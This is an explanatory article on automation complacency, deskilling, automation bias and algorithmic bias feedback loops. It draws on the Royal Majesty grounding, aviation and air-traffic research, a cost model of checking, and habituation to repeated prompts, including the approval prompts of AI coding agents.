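# Automation complacency, skill loss and the feedback loop between human and algorithmic bias

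## What it means to supervise an automated system

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, so that people notice failures late or not at all. The idea began to appear in aviation incident reports in the 1970s. Researchers now study it wherever a machine does the work and a person is responsible for the result, including on ships' bridges, in power plants and hospitals, and recently among programmers who oversee AI coding agents. Two other problems tend to accompany it. People who stop doing a task can lose the skill they need to check it, and people who work with a biased algorithm can adopt its bias and pass it on through decisions that engineers use to train the next algorithm.

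### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board later reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

About 52 minutes into the voyage, the GPS antenna cable separated at its connection, and investigators never established why. The cable was exposed in an area where people sometimes walked, and someone may have tripped over it or damaged it during maintenance. Without satellites, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only heading and speed. It chirped for one second, much like a wristwatch alarm, and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room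 behind the bridge console. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it kept steering without correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted west-south-west for more than a day. At 22:25 on 10 June it ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

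The officers did check the ship's position, plotting it on a chart every hour as the master required. But they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that fed the electronic map, so the two were bound to agree. The autopilot also had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed from its own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed inputs, the alarm was in effect comparing two results of the same calculation. The officers said they normally set the depth alarm for three metres of water under the keel, but the investigators found it at zero, the harbour setting. At three metres it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

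The ship had a second, independent receiver that used Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, and at the grounding site it gave the correct position. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the ship being some 15 miles off its track an hour later. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. A printer on the bridge also repeatedly logged courses of 197° and 000° while the ship was heading about 336°.

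The officers then had evidence from outside the ship. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target roughly where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from seeing it, and it was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer, who relieved him, never found the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

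The investigators listed the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first in their statement of probable cause. They also named the cruise line's poor training, deficiencies in the design of the equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. Complacency helps to explain why the fault lasted 34 hours, but not why it was silent. The GPS receiver had a switch for an external alarm, which the installer had left unconnected. A loud, continuous alarm would have alerted the crew soon after they left Bermuda.

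A supervisor of automation has to watch the system, compare its output with evidence from other sources, and step in when the two disagree. The crew of the Royal Majesty often watched the system but almost never made that comparison, so they saw no reason to step in. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest, and had proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

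### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper on cockpit design, printed a letter from an airline's flight training manager about good first officers who had moved from the highly automated L-1011 airliner to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. After as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011, they showed what the manager called "inactivity or complacency", and the airline doubled part of their training time. Going by the letter, they may have stopped paying attention, forgotten how to do the work, or both. The difference matters because extra flying practice will not make an inattentive pilot look at the instruments, and even an attentive pilot may have forgotten how to land.

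Complacency means monitoring a system too little for the risk. On the Royal Majesty, officers read coordinates off the GPS screen hour after hour without taking in the two short codes displayed with them, though they all knew what the codes meant. Someone who rarely checks a system that rarely fails may be using their time well, and one missed failure does not prove otherwise. But these officers can fairly be called complacent, because the Loran-C receiver was in the same chart room, where they went every hour anyway, and they were approaching one of the most dangerous stretches of the American coast.

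Reliability is the share of cases in which the automated system is right. The ship's navigation system had been highly reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought this record may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its reliability *in the case at hand* justifies. Near Bermuda, Loran-C was a fairly rough check, so an officer could reasonably have preferred the GPS. As the ship approached the American coast, Loran-C became much more accurate and an undetected error much more dangerous, so a well-calibrated officer would have relied on the GPS less and less.

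Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The second officer's lookouts kept bringing him evidence besides the map, but he relied on the map instead of weighing the two.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. For example, a programmer whose AI coding agent asks for permission before each command reads the first few requests closely. After a hundred harmless ones, she presses "approve" before she finishes reading. Unlike the officers who overlooked the codes on the GPS screen, she sees the signal and responds every time, but she no longer decides whether the command should run.

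Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A navigator who spends five years ashore and can no longer fix a position by hand is an example. Deskilling is skill decay that occurs because a machine has taken over the task, as when the same navigator stays at sea but relies on GPS. In either case, the person may be alert, sceptical and willing to step in, and still be unable to tell that anything is wrong. The Royal Majesty's officers showed little sign of this. They had trained and served on ships without integrated bridges, and when the master finally ran to the bridge and switched on the second radar, he recognised Nantucket immediately, though by then it was a few minutes too late.

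### Alerts and recommendations

Supervisors can make different errors depending on whether an automated aid gives alerts or recommendations. An alert, such as a smoke alarm, signals that something needs attention. People come to take the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong, which leads to omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A recommendation, such as a suggested diagnosis, gives an answer or a course of action. Recommendations lead to commission errors, where people follow a wrong recommendation although evidence against it was available.

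The officers of the Royal Majesty made a textbook omission error by relying on the alarm that compared positions. On earlier voyages, when the GPS lost its signal for a few minutes, the map would jump about and the alarm would usually sound. Neither happened on this voyage, so the officers assumed the GPS was working. Wiener and Curry had already asked under what conditions operators come to rely on a warning device as their primary source instead of a backup. The NTSB applied their idea to the ship, where the crew had used the alarm as the primary indication of GPS trouble, although it was meant to back up the codes on the screen.

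The second officer's mistake was closer to an error of commission. The map didn't recommend an action, but it showed a position as fact, and he acted on that position even though his lookouts' reports contradicted it.

Alerts are usually associated with omission errors and recommendations with commission errors, but a false alarm can cause a commission error because it works like bad advice. Wiener and Curry described a DC-9 whose stall warning went off during take-off from Denver, although airspeed and pitch were normal. The crew believed the warning, abandoned the take-off and overran the runway, injuring some passengers. This meets the definition of a commission error, but it was hardly careless. The crew had a split second to decide, and continuing could have been far worse if the warning had been real.

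Omission errors can also involve either complacency or automation bias. A person can miss an unflagged problem because they were not looking, or because they took the absence of a flag as proof that nothing was there. An observer often cannot tell which happened. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes both overlooking problems and following wrong advice as automation bias, and extends the term from aviation to general-purpose AI, including chatbots and tools for medical diagnosis.

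### Where the ideas came from

A crash in December 1972 made the problem hard to ignore. An Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was circling near Miami on autopilot while its crew tried to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on. Nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades on a clear night, although its instruments were working and an altitude alert can be heard on the cockpit recording.

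Accidents are rare, however, and investigators can only examine what is left. In April 1976 NASA opened a confidential reporting system through which anyone in aviation could describe a hazard. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, 62% of them from pilots and other aircrew and 34% from air traffic staff. One of the less obvious problems they identified was the growth of automation, in the air and on the ground, whose potential for serious trouble "may not be fully understood". They were concerned about warnings and alerts, and about how people coordinate when a machine passes information between them. Because the reports were voluntary, they could be used to identify problems but not to measure how common they were.

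Four years later Wiener and Curry turned such stories into research questions about how fast manual skills fade, whether periodic practice can prevent the loss, and whether a person monitoring a system is better or worse at noticing a failure than one controlling it. They suspected that an intermediate level of reliability might be the most "insidious", because it gives an impression of high reliability and leaves the operator unready for a failure. On a diagram of cockpit designs, they marked the heavily automated corner with boredom, complacency and erosion of competence. They also saw benefits in automation, and credited automatic ground-proximity warnings with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain. But they wanted data on the hazards and had only anecdotes, and they knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill as a cause. In 1981 Wiener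 called for experiments on complacency. The laboratory work that eventually followed showed that people do monitor a consistently reliable system less well.

People still cite the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who mainly studied process control, such as the running of chemical plants. She observed that a designer who thinks of the human operator as unreliable automates everything that can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

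Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they look. Taking over requires skill, and skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". The operator also needs a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone called in by an alarm has to act without it. By then something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled than usual.

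Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Managers ask operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as the officers of the Royal Majesty more or less did twelve years after Bainbridge wrote. A deeper difficulty is that operators must judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

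*Ironies of Automation* concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. It also reports a concern that the automated plants of its time depended on the skills of people who had once run them manually, skills that later generations could not be expected to have. The paper relies on reasoning and contains no experiment of its own, so it cannot show how large these effects are or how quickly they set in. It does show why they should be expected together, because automation makes the hard cases rare and also removes the practice that would prepare anyone for them.

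### From less checking to biased data

Bainbridge worried about failures that somebody eventually notices, such as a plant shutting down or a ship running aground. An algorithm that judges people can be wrong for years without causing such a noticeable failure.

Suppose a bank uses a program to score loan applications, and employees review each score before a decision is made. The program has an algorithmic bias, meaning a systematic error in one direction or against one group. It scores applicants from one district lower than their finances justify. Most scores are sensible, so the employees gradually stop opening the files and confirm scores by reflex. They tend to accept a low score even when the file contains evidence against it. After a few years, they are worse at assessing applications unaided. They may also have picked up the program's bias and mark down applicants from that district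 even when the program is switched off.

They still reject some of the scores, but not evenly. Selective override means rejecting a machine's recommendations more often for some people or cases than for others. An employee does this if she overturns low scores for applicants from her own part of town but lets the same scores stand for everyone else. Her corrections can then add to the unfairness that the bank hired her to catch.

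The bank stores all these decisions, and when it replaces the program, it trains the new one on them. This creates a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs influence the human decisions or data that later shape the system. The new program may reproduce the old bias or enlarge it. If the stored decisions include five too many rejections for every hundred applicants from the district, and the new program makes eight too many, the result is bias amplification, meaning that the output is more biased than the human judgements or data the algorithm learned from. The employees who review the new scores then have a more biased program to correct than their predecessors had, and less practice at judging applications themselves.

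## Why people look less at a machine that usually works

The bank employees who stop opening files are probably busy with other work. They have customers to see and letters to answer, and checking scores takes time away from both. Most people who supervise automation have similar competing demands, because companies automate tasks partly so that operators can do something else. The operator then has to divide attention between the other work and a machine that rarely needs checking. Most of the experimental evidence suggests that complacency is a shift of attention away from the machine and towards the tasks that still need a person.

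### Three tasks at once

Most later work starts from an experiment by a group led by Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist then at the Catholic University of America. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) first reported it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) added a second experiment, bringing the total to 40 participants.

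In the first experiment, 24 adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation on a PC. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. They also watched four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally wobbled around the middle. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted off centre, which counted as a malfunction. The computer dealt with most of these itself, turning on a red light and resetting the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the stray pointer and press the right key.

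One group's computer had constant reliability. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%) for half the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. The other group's computer switched between those two levels every ten minutes, so the two groups had equally reliable machines on average. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

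People whose computer varied in reliability caught 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for people whose computer was constantly reliable to the same degree. The groups had been equally good at monitoring the gauges by hand, and they did not differ significantly in their first ten minutes with the computer. The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to handle every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

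Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view gets firmer each time the device behaves the same way. This is less likely to happen when the machine's performance keeps changing. The researchers had not expected the two halves of the constant group to do about equally badly, since one half faced seven failures in every block and the other only two. Within this range, the machine's consistency affected how well people did, but its level of reliability made no detectable difference. However, May, Molloy and Parasuraman, also in 1993, found that people catch more failures when a machine is less reliable, though still fewer than when they do the job by hand.

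In the second experiment, the participants had only the gauges to watch. Detection was nearly perfect, whether or not the computer's reliability was constant. So over sessions of this length, a steady record produced complacency only when other tasks competed for people's attention. Another study in the 1992 report found the same competition, since people got better at tracking when the gauges and the fuel were automated. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing research and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

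### A null result

Researchers had looked for the effect earlier and missed it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours at a US Federal Aviation Administration laboratory. Sixteen aircraft moved along two routes, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same route. Half of the students had a computer that alerted them to such pairs. The computer failed to flag two pairs, one about 15 minutes in and one near the end, and each stayed on the screen for 90 seconds.

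The students with the computer found 35 of the 40 pairs it missed, and those without it found 36. The aided students were slower at the first miss, taking 28 seconds on average against 14. The researchers had expected this gap to widen over the session, but by the second miss it had narrowed to 26 seconds against 24, which was not a significant difference.

The most likely reason is that these students had nothing to do but watch the display. They also had to look out for a faulty transponder, which replaced an aircraft's altitude with three Xs, and the computer did not help with that. So even the aided students had to keep scanning the labels that would show a conflict the computer had missed. Thackray and Touchstone offered another explanation. They had told the aided group that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and students tended to take such tasks seriously. Both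 explanations may be true, but Parasuraman's participants also knew they were the backup, and knowing this did not keep them vigilant once they also had to pump fuel.

The study did find a delay at the first miss, largely because some students took very long to notice it. Later researchers have repeatedly found that people handle a machine's first failure worst because they don't expect it. With two failures per person and twenty people in each group, only a large difference in detection would have shown up.

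### Rarer failures, and where people look

A computer that misses one malfunction in eight is a poor stand-in for an autopilot that works for years, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People were less likely to catch the failure if they also had other tasks, or if it came late in the session rather than early.

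Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots choose more of their own routes. The researchers gave the controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. While the aid worked, the controllers performed better and found the work less demanding. But when it failed, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it. Eye tracking showed that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often, as the attention account predicts.

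An aid can also draw attention away while it is working. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain cases from 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden came closer together than the rules allow, although the automated conflict detector was working as designed. Their eye-tracking study in the field suggested that examining the possible conflicts the tool presents leaves controllers less time to search for others. They offered this as a possible explanation, and nobody can now check where the controllers were looking during the original incidents.

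People can look at a gauge and still miss a failure. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges on the joystick task, so that people's eyes were on the gauges whether or not they meant to check them, and people still missed failures. Similarly, drivers sometimes look straight at a cyclist and pull out without noticing them. If people can look at a display without paying attention to it, an eye tracker will underestimate complacency, and moving an important display to the middle of the screen may help less than its designer hopes.

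### When a check is worth making

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers treating missed failures as proof that operators were complacent. Nobody can watch everything at once, so a sensible operator checks each display according to how often something happens there and how much it matters, and so rarely looks at a machine that rarely fails. Eventually the machine will fail while the operator is looking elsewhere. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than the best strategy required.

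For a single decision, working out the best strategy takes four quantities:

- q, the chance that the machine is wrong in this case
- d, the chance that a check would catch the error
- L, the loss if the error goes through
- c, the cost of checking, including whatever other work it displaces

Without a check, the expected loss is q × L. With a check, the supervisor pays c for certain and still loses L if the machine is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected cost is c + q × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to

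q × d × L > c.

Suppose an uncaught error costs 1,000, and a check costs 2 and catches 80% of errors. Checking is then worthwhile when the machine's error rate, q, is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.0025, or one error in 400. If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases, a check saves 8 on average. If it is wrong once in 1,000, a check saves only 0.80 on average, which is less than it costs.

The better machine makes about ten errors in 10,000 cases, and these cost 10,000 if nobody checks. Checking every case would cost 20,000 and still miss two errors, which brings the total to 22,000. On these figures, it is sensible to accept everything from a machine that is right 99.9% of the time, even though ten people might have reason to complain about its errors.

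The error rate above which checking is worthwhile depends on the circumstances. On a busy day, a check might displace enough other work to cost 8, which raises the threshold to one error in 100. The threshold is also one in 100 if a supervisor's skill has decayed so far that she catches only a fifth of errors, so people who have become bad at checking also have less reason to do it. If an error costs 10,000, the threshold drops to one in 4,000.

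The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. The employee spends her own time on the check, but the bank or the applicant bears most of the loss from an error. If her own loss from an error is only 50, checking benefits her only when the error rate is above one in 20. She can therefore act sensibly in her own interests and still check far too little to protect everyone else.

The error rate, q, is the hardest quantity to know because a supervisor learns it mainly by checking. Someone who stops checking will not notice if it rises, so an occasional check is worthwhile even below the threshold, for the information it gives. This may also explain why Parasuraman's participants watched a variable machine more closely than a constant one, since they had less idea what it would do next.

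People who monitor a system that runs continuously, such as a ship's navigation, are right to check it less often as it becomes more reliable, but not to stop checking. Suppose faults arise f times an hour, an unnoticed fault costs k dollars an hour, and each check costs c dollars and always finds any fault. Checking every T hours then costs c/T dollars an hour. A fault lasts T/2 hours on average before a check finds it, so faults cost f × k × T/2 dollars an hour. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/(f × k)). With one fault in 1,000 hours, k at 100 and c at 2, the best interval is about 6.3 hours. If faults become four times rarer, it only doubles, to about 12.6 hours.

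Where people look seems to roughly follow this arithmetic. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, described a model in which people look at a display more if they expect something to happen there, if it matters to their task and if it stands out, and less if it takes effort to reach. The first two factors resemble q and L, and effort is part of c. The rule doesn't include whether a display stands out, though this also affects where people look. People may seldom look at a display that rarely changes and sits at the edge of the workspace, even if they know it is important.

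### Telling complacency from good sense

To establish complacency, a researcher has to show that people looked less often than the stakes justified. The 1993 experiment does not do this. Nobody specified how much a missed gauge or a wandering target mattered, and participants were told to concentrate on the other two tasks, so there is no way to calculate how often they should have looked.

Two of its results still point towards complacency. People with the constant machine missed far more failures but were no better at tracking or fuel management, so any attention they saved had no measurable benefit. People who faced seven failures in ten minutes also did no better than people who faced two. A sensible supervisor would normally check the worse machine more, unless even the better one needed checking all the time, in which case both groups were checking too little.

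Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate the missing standard. They scored each way of dividing attention in this kind of flight simulation, worked out the most efficient, and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. In their model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, but they improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency, which should get worse as trust grows. Their conclusion depends on how they scored the strategies, and an operator can improve and still be well short of the optimum. But it does show that people can have a low detection score while their monitoring is improving.

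People can also rely on a machine too little. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, compared real users of a decision aid with an ideal user. The aid improved people's judgements, but by much less than it could have. A researcher who counted only the machine errors that people missed would not detect this underuse.

A better test would give people known stakes and change one quantity at a time. If the penalty for a missed failure goes up tenfold, or the machine visibly gets worse, people with calibrated reliance will look more often, while complacent people will look about as often as before. The standard of vigilance must also be achievable. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues from research in aviation, healthcare and security that nobody, however expert or motivated, can maintain continuous, perfect vigilance, so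 an employer who demands it can call every missed failure complacency.

### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Some critics would drop the word "complacency" altogether. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) count it among the popular explanations that sound scientific but mostly rename what they are meant to explain. Saying that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent adds little to saying that they missed it. Such explanations are also hard to refute, because almost any accident can be made to fit them.

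Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, recalled an example of the circularity from the researcher John Flach. Complacency is given as the reason an operator lost situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is going on, but the lost situation awareness is also the only evidence that the operator was complacent. Dekker called complacency "in a word, nonsense" and cited Moray and Inagaki in support. Their argument does not require that conclusion, because they asked for the right standard of comparison, and an operator could still fall below it.

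Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust, and use them to make predictions. Parasuraman and Manzey defined complacency as occurring when a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than some standard or optimum, and this observably affects how the system performs. This definition avoids the circularity because the monitoring and the missed failure are observed separately. The controllers' eye movements are evidence of how they monitored that does not depend on knowing they missed the conflict.

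The experiments also tested predictions that could have failed, which is hard to do with a concept that fits every result. Parasuraman's group predicted which participants would do worse and that the gap would open gradually. Thackray and Touchstone made a similar prediction and reported that it was wrong.

The criticism applies much more strongly to accident reports. An investigator knows the outcome, rarely has any record of where people were looking, and can easily infer carelessness from the outcome. An investigator who blames complacency can also overlook the role of the equipment. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker's 2015 article, argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. The Royal Majesty fits that description well, because its autopilot and its officers had equally bad information.

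Automation complacency can be tested scientifically if researchers measure how people monitor a machine and state how much monitoring is enough. They have more often supplied the measure than the standard, and without both, the concept is mostly a way of assigning blame.

### What people say about trust

Recent studies give little support to the idea that complacency is simply too much trust, or that a questionnaire could identify the people at risk. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty US military aviators on a modern simulation related to Parasuraman's. The aviators could hand any of four tasks to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. The task mattered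 more, and they handed over tracking and fuel management most readily. They also followed more of the system's prompts to switch automation on when their workload was higher. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, and using automation is not the same as failing to monitor it.

Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalysed eye movements from the same family of tasks and measured how unpredictably people's gaze moved from one part of the screen to another. People who trusted the automation's performance more had more random eye movements, but there was no such link for trust in how it worked or in what its designers had intended. This does not show that trusting people checked less, because gaze can become more random without checks becoming less frequent.

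In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, 34 people used a simulated "Level 3" car, which drives itself under some conditions but may require the driver to take over. Those who trusted the car more looked longer and more often at displays inside it, especially a tablet, which is consistent with complacency. But Level 3 cars are designed to let drivers take their eyes off the road until alerted, so looking at the tablet may be the kind of reliance that was intended.

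Trust is probably only one of several influences on where people look. A pilot with three urgent jobs may neglect a machine she distrusts, while a colleague who trusts it has plenty of time to check it on a quiet shift. People also tend to describe their trust in general terms, but whether they look depends on their situation at the time. Planting a few known failures, or at least recording what people open and read, is a safer way to find out whether supervisors are checking than asking them how they feel about the system.

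### More automation, worse failures

Designers influence how closely people watch a machine by choosing how much of the job to give it. A cockpit system for avoiding collisions might show all nearby aircraft, show only the most dangerous one, suggest ways to avoid it, or order the pilot to climb. Each step is a higher *degree of automation*, because it leaves less of the thinking to the pilot.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they performed worse when it failed. Failures were most likely to harm performance once the automation went from informing people to choosing actions for them.

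One experiment he described used a simulated robotic arm of the kind that astronauts operate. People steered the arm unaided, steered it with an orange line showing the right path, or used an autopilot that followed the line for them. The automation worked perfectly during practice and for the first six runs. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table, and the warning for nearby hazards failed too. The autopilot gave the best results when everything worked and the worst when the coordinates were wrong. The line alone helped less, but it worsened people's performance very little when it was wrong, because they still had to watch the arm to steer it.

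The combined experiments give only limited support to the explanation that people with more automation perform worse because they know less about what is going on. Situation awareness fell as the degree of automation rose, but Wickens called the effect weak, though statistically significant, and noted that the correlation does not prove that lower awareness caused the poorer performance. People might also be slower to take over because their hands are not on the controls, or because they hesitate to overrule a machine that has been right until then.

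A steeper fall is not by itself a reason to automate less. Suppose that, compared with a system that only informs the operator, one that does the whole task is 1 point better on every run that goes well and 500 points worse on every run that fails. Full automation is then the better choice if it fails less than about once in 500 runs. A system like an autopilot may easily meet that condition. But the designer may not know the failure rate, and an operator who has stopped looking will be among the last to notice that it has changed.

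## How checking declines with repetition

People who check a machine carefully at first often check it less over time, even if the machine and their other work stay the same. Habituation, fatigue and reasonable updating about the machine's reliability can each cause this. An employer who mistakes one cause for another may choose the wrong remedy.

A habituated person has got used to a particular signal, but she may be wide awake and believe she should read every request. Fatigue is a general loss of capacity after long effort, so a tired person does worse at new tasks as well as familiar ones. Updating means revising an estimate of how often the machine is wrong. Someone who has seen it get 1,000 cases right has reason to expect fewer errors than she did at first, and may be right to check less.

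Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. Changing how a prompt looks should catch the attention of a habituated person but do little for a tired one. A night's sleep should cure ordinary fatigue and partly reverse habituation, but it should not affect someone who checks less because she has come to believe the machine is reliable. If she hears that a new version makes more mistakes, she should start checking again, while a habituated person might intend to check and still press "approve" without reading.

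Companies that make AI agents usually call the whole problem "approval fatigue". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, named it as a core vulnerability. But they describe users getting so used to confirmation prompts that they approve them without scrutiny. This is mostly habituation rather than tiredness, so a rest break may not help much.

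### Repeated warnings

Much of the laboratory evidence on habituation to prompts comes from security warnings, such as a browser's message that a connection is unsafe. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them 20 warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots of programs such as Word, each six times in random order (*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, 2020). Activity in visual areas and several other regions fell steadily over the six showings. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to screenshots, but the response to warnings faded at a similar rate. Activity rose in regions that researchers associate with mind wandering. The team also scattered 20 other screenshots through the session, showing each only once, to check for fatigue, which would have dulled the response to those as well.

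Because a 15-minute scanner session is unlike office work, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied longer periods in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They scanned people and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell during the week and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people heeded privacy warnings substantially less over time when installing apps on their mobile devices.

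Both declines were smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance, for example by jiggling or zooming in. This points to habituation, because a jiggle gives no new information about the risk and does nothing for tiredness. (One of the variations was a red background, which might suggest greater danger, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

Vance and colleagues also describe a 2013 online experiment that closely resembles approving an AI agent's commands. The researchers showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed what it said. Only 14% immediately recognised the change.

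Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people who have tuned out everyday notifications come to tune out security warnings too, possibly even when they know the difference. A user may therefore ignore a warning she has never seen before. If an agent's requests to list a folder and to delete one appear in the same box, a user who has seen a hundred harmless list requests may have learned to ignore the delete request too.

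### Rare targets

People also miss things more often when there is seldom anything to find. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues first measured this in visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when they cut the share of images containing the target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Later researchers found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Some of these targets are very rare, such as cancers in North American breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000 women.

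This is not quite the same as habituation to a warning, because every X-ray is different. Only the answer repeats, and it is nearly always "nothing there". It also differs from watching a radar screen for a brief blip, because the X-ray stays up until the radiologist moves on.

Part of the effect could be reasonable. Suppose a smudge on a baggage scan is ten times more likely to appear if the bag contains a weapon than if it doesn't. A bag with this smudge has a 91% chance of containing a weapon if half of all bags do, but only about a 9% chance if one bag in 100 does. A screener who needs more evidence when weapons are rare is using what she knows, although a 9% chance is still high enough to justify opening the bag. Early explanations of the rare-target effect were similar and held that people become biased towards answering "absent".

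Newer evidence suggests that inattention plays a larger role. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 screens each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect, which surprised the researchers. They relied on self-reports and couldn't assign anyone to daydream. But if they are right, many people miss rare targets because their attention has drifted, without weighing the odds at all.

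### When a good record misleads

Updating is the one cause of declining checks that could be sensible. Suppose a supervisor has no idea how often a machine is wrong, and treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). She then sees n outputs in a row without an error.

If the true error rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get her new estimate, she weights each possible rate by this probability and takes the average, which means dividing the integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ by the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ, both from 0 to 1. The first comes to 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second to 1/(n + 1), so her expected error rate is

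1/(n + 2).

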